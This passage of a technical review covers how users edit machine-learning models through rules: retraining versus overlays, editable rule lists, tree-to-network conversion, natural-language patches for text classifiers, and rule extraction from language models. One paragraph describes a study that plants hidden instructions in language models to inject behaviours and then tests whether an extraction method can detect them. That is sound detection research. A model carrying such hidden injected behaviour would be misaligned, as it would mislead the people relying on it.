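Alkan and colleagues compared FROTE with both versions of the overlay on their three two-class datasets. Each of 50 runs used three rules, and half of the cases covered by the rules went into the training data. The table shows the average change in 1 − *J*, weighted by coverage in the test data, apparently relative to the model before any edit. Positive numbers are improvements.

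| Dataset | Model | Soft overlay | Hard overlay | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | −0.008 | −0.237 | +0.030 |
| Breast cancer | Random forest | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| Breast cancer | LightGBM | +0.006 | −0.207 | +0.033 |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | +0.001 | −0.158 | +0.014 |
| Mushroom | Random forest | +0.001 | −0.153 | +0.009 |
| Mushroom | LightGBM | −0.017 | −0.150 | +0.009 |
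| Adult | Logistic regression | −0.015 | −0.107 | +0.025 |
| Adult | Random forest | +0.114 | −0.121 | +0.036 |
| Adult | LightGBM | +0.102 | −0.018 | +0.240 |

They conclude that FROTE did significantly better on all the datasets. Their figures for the Adult data contradict this, because the soft overlay improved the random forest three times as much as FROTE did. FROTE's +0.240 for LightGBM also looks suspiciously large next to +0.025 and +0.036. If it is a misprint for 0.024, the soft overlay did better there too.

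The hard overlay's poor totals come from cases outside the rules. On the mushroom data, it raised agreement by about 0.20, roughly four times as much as FROTE did, but its F1 outside the rules fell by about 0.17, while FROTE's hardly changed. On the breast cancer data, its F1 outside the rules fell by about 0.3.

The hard overlay did not always impose a feedback rule's class, even on cases the rule covered. With logistic regression on the breast cancer data, it raised agreement by an average of 0.021, with a standard deviation of 0.232. A spread that wide around so small an average means agreement must have fallen in some runs, which could not happen if the overlay always imposed the rule's class. The likely cause is that the overlay assigns the opposite class to cases that satisfy only the original clause, even when another feedback rule covers them.

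The comparison put the overlay at a disadvantage because the rules were random alterations, some of which reversed what the model had learned. The evidence so far favours retraining when a rule differs greatly from the model. Nobody has compared the two methods on small corrections like the bank's, so it is unclear which is better for a modest change of threshold.

### What retraining costs

FROTE retrains the model once per round, so 200 rounds with a model that takes five minutes to train would take nearly 17 hours. Alkan and colleagues stopped any run that exceeded 24 hours. They also tried to predict the effect of each base row with a simpler model that learns one case at a time, but this was still too slow to be practical.

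The bank also needs the training records and the right to retrain. If it rents its model from a supplier, it may have neither, whereas an overlay needs only the model's predictions. Undoing an edit is slower than with an overlay, because the bank must retrain the model without the artificial rows.

Retraining can also change decisions for people the edited rule doesn't cover. An F1 score that stays at 0.90 doesn't rule this out, since the model may correct some old errors and make as many new ones. An applicant whom the old model would have approved for a loan might then be refused, with no edited rule to explain the refusal.

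Retraining is worth these drawbacks when many feedback rules have accumulated, when extra runs of the model at prediction time are too slow, or when a policy is permanent. Daly and colleagues suggest that the two methods could also be used in sequence, with a rule eventually moving from the overlay into training as a constraint.

### Newer ways to train with rules

Recent work makes the constraint stricter or the artificial data more realistic. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) builds rules into a neural network. Each rule applies to a region of inputs and permits a set of outputs there. A final layer moves the network's output to the nearest permitted one. Training includes this layer, so the earlier layers adapt to it.

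If the network gives applicant G an approval score of 0.3 and the rule requires at least 0.5, the layer returns 0.5. It does the same for K, so this is also a hard constraint, but the network has been trained with it.

Guaranteeing that a model follows the rules can take a lot of computation. When each rule permits several separate sets of outputs, the exact method has to consider every combination, so ten active rules with two alternatives each require 1,024. A rule that only assigns a class permits a single connected range of scores, and for such rules Pal and Li's less computationally demanding method gives the same result. They report that the rules were always satisfied in simulated control tasks and in classifying cells from genetic data, but they did not test rules that users had edited.

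Chen and colleagues take a softer approach in CoExplain, which turns a user's tree into a neural network and trains it further. The training minimises

*L* = *L*(data) + *λ_b* *L*(behaviour) + *λ_t* *L*(topology).

The first term measures errors on the training labels. The second measures how much the predictions of the tree extracted from the network differ from those of the user's tree, and the third reflects how many insertions, deletions and changes separate the two trees. Users set the two *λ* values with sliders, one for similarity of predictions and one for similarity of structure.

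This suits a user who knows roughly what the rule should be but is unsure of the numbers. It could work against the bank, because the old records still follow the old limit and the data term would pull a threshold of 26 back towards 30. The loan officer would have to lock the threshold. Even then, if she let other parts of the network change, they could adjust to fit the old refusals.

A better generator could also replace FROTE's method of making applicants, which fills in numerical features one at a time and so may combine an age close to M's with a length of employment close to N's. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes layers that can be added to a generative network to keep its rows within stated constraints. The newest layer accepts "or" constraints, which can express rules such as "if age is below 30, then years in employment are below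 14". In *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025), five generators with this layer produced no violations on five datasets. With an older layer that handles only simple inequalities, 24 of the 25 generator-dataset combinations violated some of the "or" constraints. The bank would still have to label the generated rows by its rule and retrain the model.

Rules seem to help generators most when real data is scarce. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) compared rows generated from a prompt alone with rows generated under rules extracted from the data. With only 30 real rows, the rule-guided rows followed the rules more closely and were more useful for training. This fits FROTE's larger gains when the training data had no cases that its rules covered. However, the rules in the 2025 paper described patterns already in the data, while the bank's rule describes one that its records don't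 yet contain.

*Talking Trees* (2025) does without the original model. A language model builds a decision tree under constraints the user states in words, such as a business rule or a feature missing from the old records. The tree then makes predictions without the language model.

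## Making the edited rules the model itself

If the bank decides loans by the rules themselves, the rules don't have to match another model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate must be wrong in some cases, because one that always agreed with the model would make the model unnecessary. A surrogate with 90% fidelity misdescribes one decision in ten, and anyone looking for the cause of a bad decision has to troubleshoot both the surrogate and the model.

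Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the CORELS algorithm found a list of three rules that produced false positives and false negatives about as often as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Judges can see what the list leaves out, but many may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

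CORELS minimises the share of misclassified training cases plus *λ* times the number of rules. With *λ* at 0.01, a rule stays only if it removes at least one percentage point of error, so a policy that affects fewer than 1% of people would have no rule of its own for a user to edit.

Rudin suspects that short, accurate rules exist for many problems because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and a large set probably contains a simple model. If she is right, experts can often adapt rules to their own knowledge without losing accuracy. The bank's new age limit is a different kind of edit because it is meant to contradict the old data.

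### What short rules cost in accuracy

Daly and colleagues objected that rules as accurate as a complex model might be too numerous to read. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) report figures from 30 tabular datasets in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*. FERL is their own method.

| Method | Average accuracy | Rules or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| SamRuLe (rule lists) | 70.5% | 15 |
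| FERL, compact | 77.8% | 6 |
| FIGS | 80.6% | 28 |
| CART (a standard decision tree) | 79.8% | 175 |
| FERL, deep | 83.2% | 143 |
| Random forest | 86.6% | not counted |

The six-rule model is almost nine points less accurate than the forest, and the 143-rule model is still more than three points less accurate. The most accurate rules in the table are also awkward to edit. In FERL, a case can partially satisfy a condition, and the prediction combines evidence from several rules. FIGS adds up the outputs of several small trees. Changing one rule in either model shifts a total and may not change the decision. CART sends each case to exactly one leaf, so editing a leaf has a definite effect, but its 175 leaves are a lot to read.

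These averages hide large differences between problems. *XNNTab* (2025) compared decision trees with three black-box models on seven datasets, and the trees' F1 score, averaged over the classes, was between 0.016 and 0.190 below the best of the three. The tree beat the random forest on two of the datasets. The bank therefore has to measure the gap on its own data. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

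She also maintains that the gap is often negligible when the features are meaningful, and that tests on fixed datasets miss a benefit of readable models. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results led to better data and significantly better predictions. Not all of her evidence is about rules. She reports no difference in performance between interpretable and black-box entries in FICO's 2018 credit-scoring competition, but the interpretable entry that won a prize was an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each feature. BRCG's rules were 1.4 points behind a random forest on FICO data.

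Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven interpretable classifiers on 79 datasets. They found no stable ranking, except that one kind of additive model had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did poorly. They included no black box, so their results don't settle Rudin's dispute, but they suggest that the bank would lose little if it chose a tree over another readable format for ease of editing.

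The bank can also use a complex model to find better rules. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), sets of 5 to 30 rules extracted from tree ensembles were consistently more accurate than other small tree-based models. The bank could train an ensemble, extract a short rule set, edit it and discard the ensemble.

Another compromise is to let a small tree decide the cases it handles well and pass the rest to a black box. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) found no evidence on 13 datasets that trees did this better or worse than ordered lists deciding the same share of cases. Edits take effect exactly as written in the cases the rules decide, but the black box still decides the rest and cannot be edited this way.

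Another of Rudin's answers to the problem of length is that even if a rule set for refusing loans has hundreds of clauses, a refused applicant needs to see only one that she satisfies, because that clause is enough to explain the refusal. This helps applicants more than editors. If an applicant satisfies three refusal clauses, relaxing the one she was shown won't reverse the refusal, and the officer has to find the other two.

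### Editing an ordered list

In *Editable Machine Learning Models?*, Vojíř and Kliegr describe an editor they built for rules that make the predictions themselves. It is part of EasyMiner, a web program that searches data for rules and arranges them in an ordered list. A default rule at the end decides every case that satisfies none of the others. EasyMiner sorts the rules by confidence, the share of cases satisfying a rule's clause that also have its class. If two rules tie, the one with higher support goes first. Support is the number of cases that satisfy the clause and have the class.

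Suppose that H is the only one of the ten earlier applicants with missed repayments. With the old model's decisions as labels, the list could be:

| Position | Rule | Confidence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IF income > 120k, THEN approve | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | IF missed repayments, THEN refuse | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | IF age > 30 AND income > 50k, THEN approve | 75% | 3 |
| Default | refuse | | |

This list reproduces all ten decisions. Users can add or delete rules, change their conditions, and move a rule by typing a new confidence or support. If the loan officer raises the age rule's confidence to 100%, that rule ties with the other two and goes to the top because it has the most support. H is 36 and earns 58k, so he now reaches the age rule before the one about missed repayments, and the list approves him. The other nine decisions stay the same.

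The 100% no longer describes the data, since the rule is still correct for only three of the four people it covers. Vojíř and Kliegr avoided this confusion in their online trials by replacing confidence with a whole number giving the rule's position.

If the officer restores the original order and lowers the age limit to 26, the list approves G and also L, the 28-year-old who earns 52k. It still refuses H and K because of their missed repayments. The overlay could not produce these four results with either kind of constraint, because the soft one refused L and the hard one approved H and K. The list succeeds because it has a separate rule for missed repayments. Without that rule, K would get a loan, because there is no other model behind the list to refuse him.

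After an edit, the user can rescore the list on a test dataset. In Vojíř and Kliegr's example, ten rules classify 19 of 20 animals correctly. Rescoring on the ten applicants' old labels would mislead the officer. Lowering the age limit reduces the score from ten to nine, because G's record still has the label "refuse". The mistaken reordering also reduces it to nine. Moving the rule about missed repayments to the top would change the decision for anyone with missed repayments and an income above 120k, but the score stays at ten because the test data contains no such person.

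Participants in the first online trial mostly deleted rules, which was the easiest operation, so Vojíř and Kliegr asked later participants to make several edits of each kind. Judging by the logs, people seemed to find it hard to connect a change in accuracy with their edits, and the editor had no easy way to undo an edit. Vojíř and Kliegr suggest a future version could show the effect of each edit before the user confirms it.

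### Converting a tree into a network

EasyMiner leaves the user to find better thresholds by trial and error. Chen and colleagues designed CoExplain to improve the user's rules by further training. The program first fits a decision tree to the predictions of a trained neural network, choosing the depth that gives the highest fidelity. The user rewrites this tree, and the program converts the result into a new network.

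Take a tree with two decision nodes. It refuses anyone with an income of 50k or less. Among the others, it approves people over 26 and refuses the rest. In the first layer of the network, each node becomes a pair of neurons, one for each answer to its test:

- *a₁* = 1 if income − 50 > 0, and 0 otherwise
- *a₂* = 1 if 50 − income ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise
- *a₃* = 1 if age − 26 > 0, and 0 otherwise
- *a₄* = 1 if 26 − age ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

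The next layer has one neuron for each path through the tree. A path with two conditions needs an AND, which CoExplain calculates as max(0, *p* + *q* − 1). The result is 1 if *p* and *q* are both 1, and 0 if either is 0. The paths are:

- low income: *r₁* = *a₂*
- higher income and over 26: *s* = max(0, *a₁* + *a₃* − 1)
- higher income and 26 or younger: *r₂* = max(0, *a₁* + *a₄* − 1)

The output layer joins paths that lead to the same class with an OR, computed as their sum capped at 1. The score for approval is min(1, *s*), and the score for refusal is min(1, *r₁* + *r₂*).

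G is 28 and earns 60k, so *a₁* and *a₃* are 1 while *a₂* and *a₄* are 0. This gives *s* = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1, *r₁* = 0 and *r₂* = max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. Approval scores 1 and refusal scores 0, which matches the tree. The scores also match the tree for every other applicant, so the conversion is exact at this stage.

### The effect of smooth thresholds

Chen and colleagues then have to change the first layer to make the network trainable. Training adjusts each number according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. If a neuron jumps from 0 to 1 at an age limit of 26, moving the limit to 26.1 usually changes no decisions, so training can't adjust it. They replace the jump with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), where *z* is the distance from the threshold. The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the threshold.

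The table shows the result before any further training for G and for Q, a new applicant who only just passes both tests.

| Applicant | Income | Age | *a₁* | *a₃* | Approval score | Refusal score | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 60k | 28 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.119 | approve | approve |
| Q | 50.5k | 27 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.354 | 0.378 | approve | refuse |

Q satisfies both conditions, but each neuron's output is well below 1, and the AND subtracts both shortfalls. The network therefore refuses someone the user's tree approves. Chen and colleagues describe the conversion as exact, which is true of the version with jumps but not of the network they train.

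How many people this affects depends on the units. Programmers often rescale features before training a network. If income were in units of 25k and age in units of 12 years, even G would score only 0.14 for approval and 0.46 for refusal. Making the sigmoids ten times steeper in the original units would give Q a score of 0.993 for approval. But steep sigmoids are almost flat away from the threshold, which would make training difficult again.

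After training, CoExplain fits a new tree to the network and shows it to the user. That tree is again a surrogate, so Rudin's objection applies to it unless the bank discards the network and makes its decisions with the displayed tree.

### Updating thresholds or the whole tree

CoExplain offers two kinds of further training. One, the threshold update, changes only the thresholds in the first layer, so the tree keeps its conditions and their order. Each threshold appears in two neurons, and both have to move by the same amount to represent one condition. If the user locks a threshold, the program freezes both neurons.

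A structure update can change every number in the network. The program adds spare neurons with weights of zero when it converts the tree, and training can turn these into new conditions. Training can also drop or rearrange the user's conditions. Locking a rule is less secure here. The program can freeze a rule completely, but Chen and colleagues warn that this may keep accuracy low, and prefer to penalize changes to it more heavily. The officer's age limit could then still move if changing it improved the fit to the old records enough.

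The training loss given earlier combines errors on the data with differences from the user's tree in behaviour and topology. The topology term uses the tree edit distance *d*, the number of insertions, deletions and updates needed to turn the tree extracted from the network into the user's.

If training moves the age limit in the small tree from 26 to 28, the distance is 1. Moving it from 26 to 60 also counts as one update, although it would change far more decisions. Adding a test for missed repayments before the approval takes two insertions, one for the test and one for its "refuse" leaf. Testing age before income takes two updates but changes no decisions. The behaviour term is necessary because the distance counts edits to the tree rather than changes in its decisions.

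The program extracts the tree outside the network, so during training it can't calculate how a small change in a weight would affect *d*. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second model that uses the network's weights to predict the distance, and *d̂* is its prediction. As printed, the topology term is the squared difference between *d̂* and *d*, which is zero whenever the prediction is correct, even if the trees are far apart. To keep the new tree close to the user's, the program would have to penalise the predicted distance itself, which it presumably does.

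One participant's tree rose from 66.0% to 73.8% accuracy on the training data over three rounds of suggestions and edits. Each combination of training and similarity sliders has a price:

| Setting | What the user keeps | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | every condition and threshold | any accuracy the data could add |
| Threshold update | the conditions and their order | the exact cut-offs, unless locked, and any chance of gaining a missing condition |
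| Structure update, both similarities high | most of the tree and its decisions | much of the possible gain in accuracy |
| Structure update, only prediction similarity high | most decisions | the reasoning as the user laid it out |
| Structure update, only structure similarity high | a familiar-looking tree | some of the decisions it used to make |
| Structure update, both similarities low | only what the data supports | control over the rules |

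For an official age limit, the officer should use the threshold update and lock the income threshold as well as the age limit. Otherwise training could raise the income threshold to 65k to fit the old refusals, and G would still not get a loan. With both locked, this small tree has nothing left to train, so the bank might as well use it directly.

The method can handle much larger trees than people can read. A full tree with ten levels of tests has 1,023 decision nodes, and Chen and colleagues calculate that it would need 20,460 neurons. They suggest dividing large problems into modules that users can edit separately. To demonstrate this, they turned a textbook's nine steps for reading electrocardiograms into nine trees and trained a network from each. The combined system reached 92.0% accuracy on 21 diagnoses. This may overstate its performance if each diagnosis is counted separately, because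 most patients have only a few of them and always answering "no" would also score well. On a measure that is less sensitive to this problem, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.836. The rules came from the textbook, so the demonstration did not test whether doctors could edit one module without disrupting others that depend on its output.

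## Editing text classifiers and language models through rules

Before users can edit a text model through rules, someone has to supply conditions that a person can understand and a program can test. Rules about loan applications can refer directly to fields such as age and income, but a restaurant review is a sequence of words. BRCG could use "contains the word *bomb*" as a condition, but it would hold both for a review that calls the tacos "the bomb" and for a report that police found a bomb in the restaurant. A neural network's internal numbers may distinguish the two, but people can't interpret a condition such as "unit 412 is above 0.7".

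### Conditions from grammar

Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019) based their rule conditions on grammar in *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics*. Existing software can mark who does what to whom in a sentence, and when. A condition can test a property, such as whether the action is in the past tense, or check whether a word is in a dictionary, such as a list of verbs for buying. Six properties and 33 dictionaries gave 183 conditions, which a neural learning method combined into rules in disjunctive normal form.

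The program RulesLearner let engineers approve or reject the learned rules and add or drop conditions. When an engineer dropped a condition, the program showed the new precision (the share of matched sentences that are relevant), the new recall (the share of relevant sentences that the rules match) and examples of the newly matched sentences. EasyMiner did not offer this preview. The approved rules made the predictions directly, so edits took effect exactly as written.

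The task was to find which sentences in procurement contracts were about communication between the parties. The training data was 28,174 sentences from 149 IBM contracts, and the test data was 1,259 sentences from 11 contracts of other companies.

| Model | F1 on the test contracts |
|---|---|
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.36 to 0.44, depending on its size |
| Rules from scratch, engineer of similar experience to the editors | 0.22 |
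| Rules from scratch, engineer with over ten years' experience | 0.56 |
| Learned rules edited by four engineers | 0.55, 0.39, at most 0.23, and 0.11 |

The third editor's low recall of 0.13 limited F1 to about 0.23, even with perfect precision. The less experienced engineer who started from scratch had a recall of 0.11, which limits F1 to about 0.20, so the printed 0.22 is probably an error.

After about half an hour of work, one editor clearly beat the network and another matched it. The best editor's recall was only 0.39, which implies a precision of about 0.9. The rules were rarely wrong when they matched a sentence, but they missed most of the relevant sentences. In interviews before the study, engineers said recall was by far the hardest part of writing rules, because it requires thinking of phrasings they have not yet seen.

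The editor who scored 0.11 had scored 0.78 on the training contracts. Her screen always showed the training score, and Yang and colleagues suspect that she built her rules around it. If so, showing people a live accuracy score can lead them to write rules that overfit.

Yang and colleagues also pooled the rules of every group of three editors. Three pools scored 0.55 and one scored 0.42, so pooling did not improve on the best editor alone. Yang and colleagues state that the experts beat the LSTM by 35.58% to 43.72%, but these figures are the LSTM's own F1 scores. The pools' average of 0.52 is 18% to 45% higher than those scores.

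The study involved only six engineers, so these results are largely anecdotal. It also did not evaluate the unedited learned rules, so it cannot show how much the edits contributed.

### One patch in two steps

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, let developers write conditions in ordinary English and trained a network to test them. A patch is a feedback rule such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". One component, the gate, estimates the probability *g* that the condition *c* holds for a text *x*. Another, the interpreter *I*, makes a new prediction from the text and the patch's consequence *q*. The system mixes this with the original model's prediction *f*:

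*g*(*x*, *c*) × *I*(*x*, *q*) + [1 − *g*(*x*, *c*)] × *f*(*x*)

The numbers below are invented. Each prediction is the probability that the text is positive.

| Text | Original prediction | Gate | Interpreter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tacos were the bomb | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Police found a bomb in the restaurant | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

In the first text, the gate classifies "the bomb" as a description of tacos and tacos as food, without the developer having to list every kind of food. The interpreter's prediction therefore dominates, and the result becomes positive. In the second text, the gate is almost closed, so the original prediction hardly changes.

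Other patches specify the label directly, such as "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative". They need no interpreter and work like the hard constraint in the overlay for tabular data, except that the final prediction keeps part of the original one when the gate's output is uncertain.

Murty and colleagues trained both components once, on artificial sentences built from templates. Some contained made-up words such as "wug", which meant something good in one example and bad in another, so the network could find the meaning only by reading the patch. Without this technique, accuracy on tests where the patch mattered fell from 70.6% to 55.6%. Afterwards, developers could add, rewrite or delete patches without retraining.

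The table compares the patches with two simpler ways of using them: converting them into text-matching rules, and putting them in front of the model's input as a prompt.

| Test | Original model | Patches | Text matching | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that mention stars, accuracy | 93.1 | 94.5 | 92.7 | 90.8 |
| Reviews with slang, accuracy | 89.1 | 93.2 | 91.9 | 85.2 |
| The slang words in their usual sense, accuracy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 70.1 |
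| Clothing reviews, accuracy | 89.6 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Recognising married couples in text, F1 | 65.5 | 72.9 | 61.0 | 65.7 |

Text matching helped with slang but also changed predictions where the same words had their usual meaning. The prompt did even worse, but the model was T5-large, and current language models follow written instructions far better.

A more direct test of control used restaurant reviews that praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse. Patches that tied the label to either the food or the service raised the share of predictions that matched the patch from 52.1% to 79.6%. Where a patch did not apply, 99.4% of predictions stayed the same.

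On the task about married couples, six of the seven patches lowered F1 from the original 65.5 when used alone. The worst patch used the correct rule that two people are not married if one is the other's daughter. It lowered F1 to 49.4 because its gate opened for texts that did not meet the condition. With all seven patches available, the system used only the one with the highest gate value for each text, and the ranking of gate values was more reliable than the values themselves. Even then, the text met the chosen patch's condition in only 42.9% of the cases where the patched model changed a prediction.

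The condition "age > 26" cannot fail this way, because anyone can work out whom it covers. The coverage of a condition written in English depends on the gate, so a developer can write a correct rule and still damage the model. Deleting a patch is also risky, because another patch may then rank first for texts it does not fit.

Patches saved labelling work. On the tasks about star reviews and married couples, the original model needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patched one. It needed only 16 for slang, but training on slang examples made it worse at the words' usual meanings. The system cannot combine patches, so a patch stating that caviar is a food does not help it apply another patch about food to caviar.

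Murty and colleagues wrote their patches as corrections after reading 10 to 20 of the model's errors, without extracting any rules from the model to find out what it was doing.

### Rules from a language model's behaviour

More recent work on language models has focused on extracting rules. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, made up for the lack of features by asking each model to rate topics from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as how common or positive they are. He then measured properties of the model's explanations of those topics, including length and readability, and extracted rules linking the two sets of scores.

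He first planted rules in five models through hidden instructions, so that he had a correct answer to check against. One instruction was to write several paragraphs about topics that were uncommon and at least moderately positive. His method, RuleSHAP, ranked an exact match for the planted rule first in 57% of cases on average, compared with 31% for RuleFit, an established method. For the most complicated rules, which applied to several separate ranges of a score, RuleSHAP's figure was 40%.

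Sovrano changed the models' behaviour by planting rules, then checked whether RuleSHAP could recover them. This is a stricter test than fidelity because it shows whether the extracted conditions are the real ones. But RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, far too many for a user to review. The experiment also reversed the order of editing, in which a user changes a rule to change the model's behaviour. In a small case study without planted rules, Sovrano used extracted rules to decide when to steer a model's output, but no user had changed those rules.

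*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) covers language models that judge other texts, for example as harmful or safe. Its rules have the form "IF one concept is present DESPITE others". For one judge, fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% across seven datasets. It was highest on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a rule that always predicted "harmful" might do nearly as well. These rules assign a class, as the bank's do, so they would be well suited to editing, but the method only describes the judge.

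### Rules from inside a language model

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules in the attention layers of GPT-2 small, which pass information from earlier words to later ones. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into features that ideally each stand for something recognisable. In their example of a simple rule, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. An absence rule blocks this if the city is Montreal. Counting rules depend on how often a word appears.

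Two scores determine the first two kinds of rule. The attention score measures how strongly a later feature draws on an earlier one, and the value score measures whether the earlier feature promotes or suppresses the output. If both scores are positive, the result is a simple rule. If another earlier feature attracts more attention and has a negative value score, that feature suppresses the output.

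Most features took around 100 simple rules to describe well, and the descriptions were worse in later layers. Friedman and colleagues tested the absence rules by adding the suppressing word to the start of a text one to four times, and the feature grew weaker with each copy. They changed only the text. Editing an absence rule in the model would be difficult because every rule in an attention head gets its scores from the same weight matrices. Changing the weights to remove the exception for Montreal would probably change other rules.

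*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) links rules most closely to internal changes. Its method, MechaRule, has a language model compare correct and incorrect answers and propose conditions, such as "first operand divisible by 3" and "result between 175 and 200" for arithmetic. After extracting rules for when the model succeeds, MechaRule replaces the values of groups of neurons with their averages. It discards groups that have little effect and splits the others until it reaches single neurons. Then, for each influential neuron, it extracts a rule that predicts the problems on which replacing that neuron's value changes the outcome.

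Qwen2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, solved 71.8% of the arithmetic problems. MechaRule found 135 influential neurons in it, and 114 of them had rules that predicted their effects well on new problems. For every correct answer tested, replacing at least one of the 135 neurons' values made the answer wrong. For 72.8% of the wrong answers, replacing at least one made the answer right.

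The 72.8% figure allows a different neuron for each problem, chosen after seeing which one works, and the same replacement may make other answers wrong. It is therefore not an accuracy gain that anyone could get by switching neurons off. Sovrano and colleagues treat editing as a later step outside their method, so if a user changed "result between 175 and 200" to "result between 175 and 250", the model's calculations would stay the same.

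### Editing facts through general rules

In *RuleEdit*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025) start from rules and do change what a language model answers. Their benchmark is unrelated to Lee and Teo's clinical system of the same name. Methods for updating facts usually edit one fact at a time, and many edits can damage a model. When Zhou and colleagues used the editing method ROME repeatedly on LLaMA-2-7B, the success rate of the edits fell from 93.33% to 6.44%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 97.65% to zero. The 97.65% is far above this model's usual score on those problems, so it may be a relative figure.

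One general rule could replace many such edits. For example, a law may set the same penalty for every driver whose breath alcohol is between 0.20% and 0.80%. After an edit to this rule, the model should give the new penalty for a driver at 0.56% without a separate edit.

The method, Rule-Transfer Editing (RTE), compresses each rule into a set of numbers, which it stores in a bank. For each question, it combines the relevant rules and feeds them into the model's attention layers without changing the model's own weights. The table shows F1 after all the edits in the mixed test set have been applied. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

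| Method | The rule itself | The rule reworded | Cases under the rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| GRACE | 85.8 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 30.6 |
| RTE | 38.8 | 38.0 | 39.3 | 38.7 |

GRACE, which stores edits in a memory, reproduced the rules but could hardly apply them. RTE applied them much more often, but it scored 39.3, so many of its answers were still wrong. After three edits, ROME averaged 91.5 and RTE 68.8, although RTE was ahead on the legal rules. After ten edits, RTE had the higher average, 49.8 to ROME's 36.9.

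Unlike Murty and colleagues' method, RTE has no gate to decide whether a stored rule should affect a question, and Zhou and colleagues suggest adding one. They took their rules from laws, classes of medicines and historical events, partly with the help of another language model. The rules describe information the model should use and were not extracted to explain its existing behavior.

### The missing step

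Methods exist for extracting rules from large language models and for altering the models' answers, but no published method appears to combine them so that a user can edit an extracted rule and make the model follow the edited version. There is therefore also no test of whether a model changed this way follows the edited rule on the cases it covers and behaves as before on everything else.

MechaRule offers a possible starting point. Sovrano and colleagues note that when a neuron's rule depends only on the prompt, a program could check the rule while the model runs and switch the neuron off only when the rule holds. A user could then change which problems the intervention affects by narrowing the rule's range. But the edit would still not specify what the model should answer instead, whereas the bank's age rule assigns "approve".

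## Testing an edit before and after it takes effect

A bank can test an edited loan model on its own records before using it on real applications. Suppose it has lowered the age limit from 30 to 26, retrained its model to follow the new rule, and set aside 10,000 past applicants for testing. It should check for conflicts with other rules before measuring accuracy, because accuracy figures mean little while two rules give different answers for the same person.

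### Conflicts between feedback rules

Suppose the risk department has added a feedback rule of its own: IF missed repayments, THEN refuse. Applicant K, who is 28 and has missed repayments, meets the conditions of both this rule and the new approval rule, so the two conflict.

A program can find such conflicts by comparing the clauses' conditions. If one clause requires an age above 30 and the other an age of 26 or less, nobody can satisfy both. If none of the conditions exclude each other, someone could satisfy both clauses. Searching the records for people like K is less reliable, because the first such person may not apply until next month.

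Daly and colleagues refer readers to Lindgren's *Methods for Rule Conflict Resolution* (2004) for the analysis of conflicts. Lindgren compares nine methods for unordered rules learned from data. In his example, three rules cover the same new case, and the training data contains 40 positive and 40 negative cases.

| Rule | Predicts | Positive cases covered | Negative cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
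| R1 | positive | 12 | 3 |
| R2 | positive | 14 | 3 |
| R3 | negative | 6 | 27 |

The method from CN2, an early rule learner, adds up the cases the rules cover in each class. This gives 32 positives and 33 negatives, so it predicts negative. Naive Bayes multiplies the shares of each class that the individual rules cover. This gives 0.5 × 12/40 × 14/40 × 6/40 = 0.0079 for positive and 0.5 × 3/40 × 3/40 × 27/40 = 0.0019 for negative, so it predicts positive.

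Another method follows the rule with the highest confidence. Lindgren gets a negative answer with this method because he divides each count by the 40 cases in the class. He should divide by the number of cases the rule covers, which gives a confidence of 14/17 (82.4%) for R2 and 27/33 (81.8%) for R3. R2's confidence is very slightly higher, so the answer is positive.

Lindgren's method, Recursive Induction, learns new rules from only the cases that the conflicting rules cover, and repeats this if the new rules conflict too. Conflicts arose in 31 of his 40 datasets. Recursive Induction was more accurate than CN2's method on 28 of those 31 and less accurate on one. On tic-tac-toe, its accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 85.7% for CN2's method. Recursive Induction is slower, however, because it has to learn new rules whenever it meets a new conflict.

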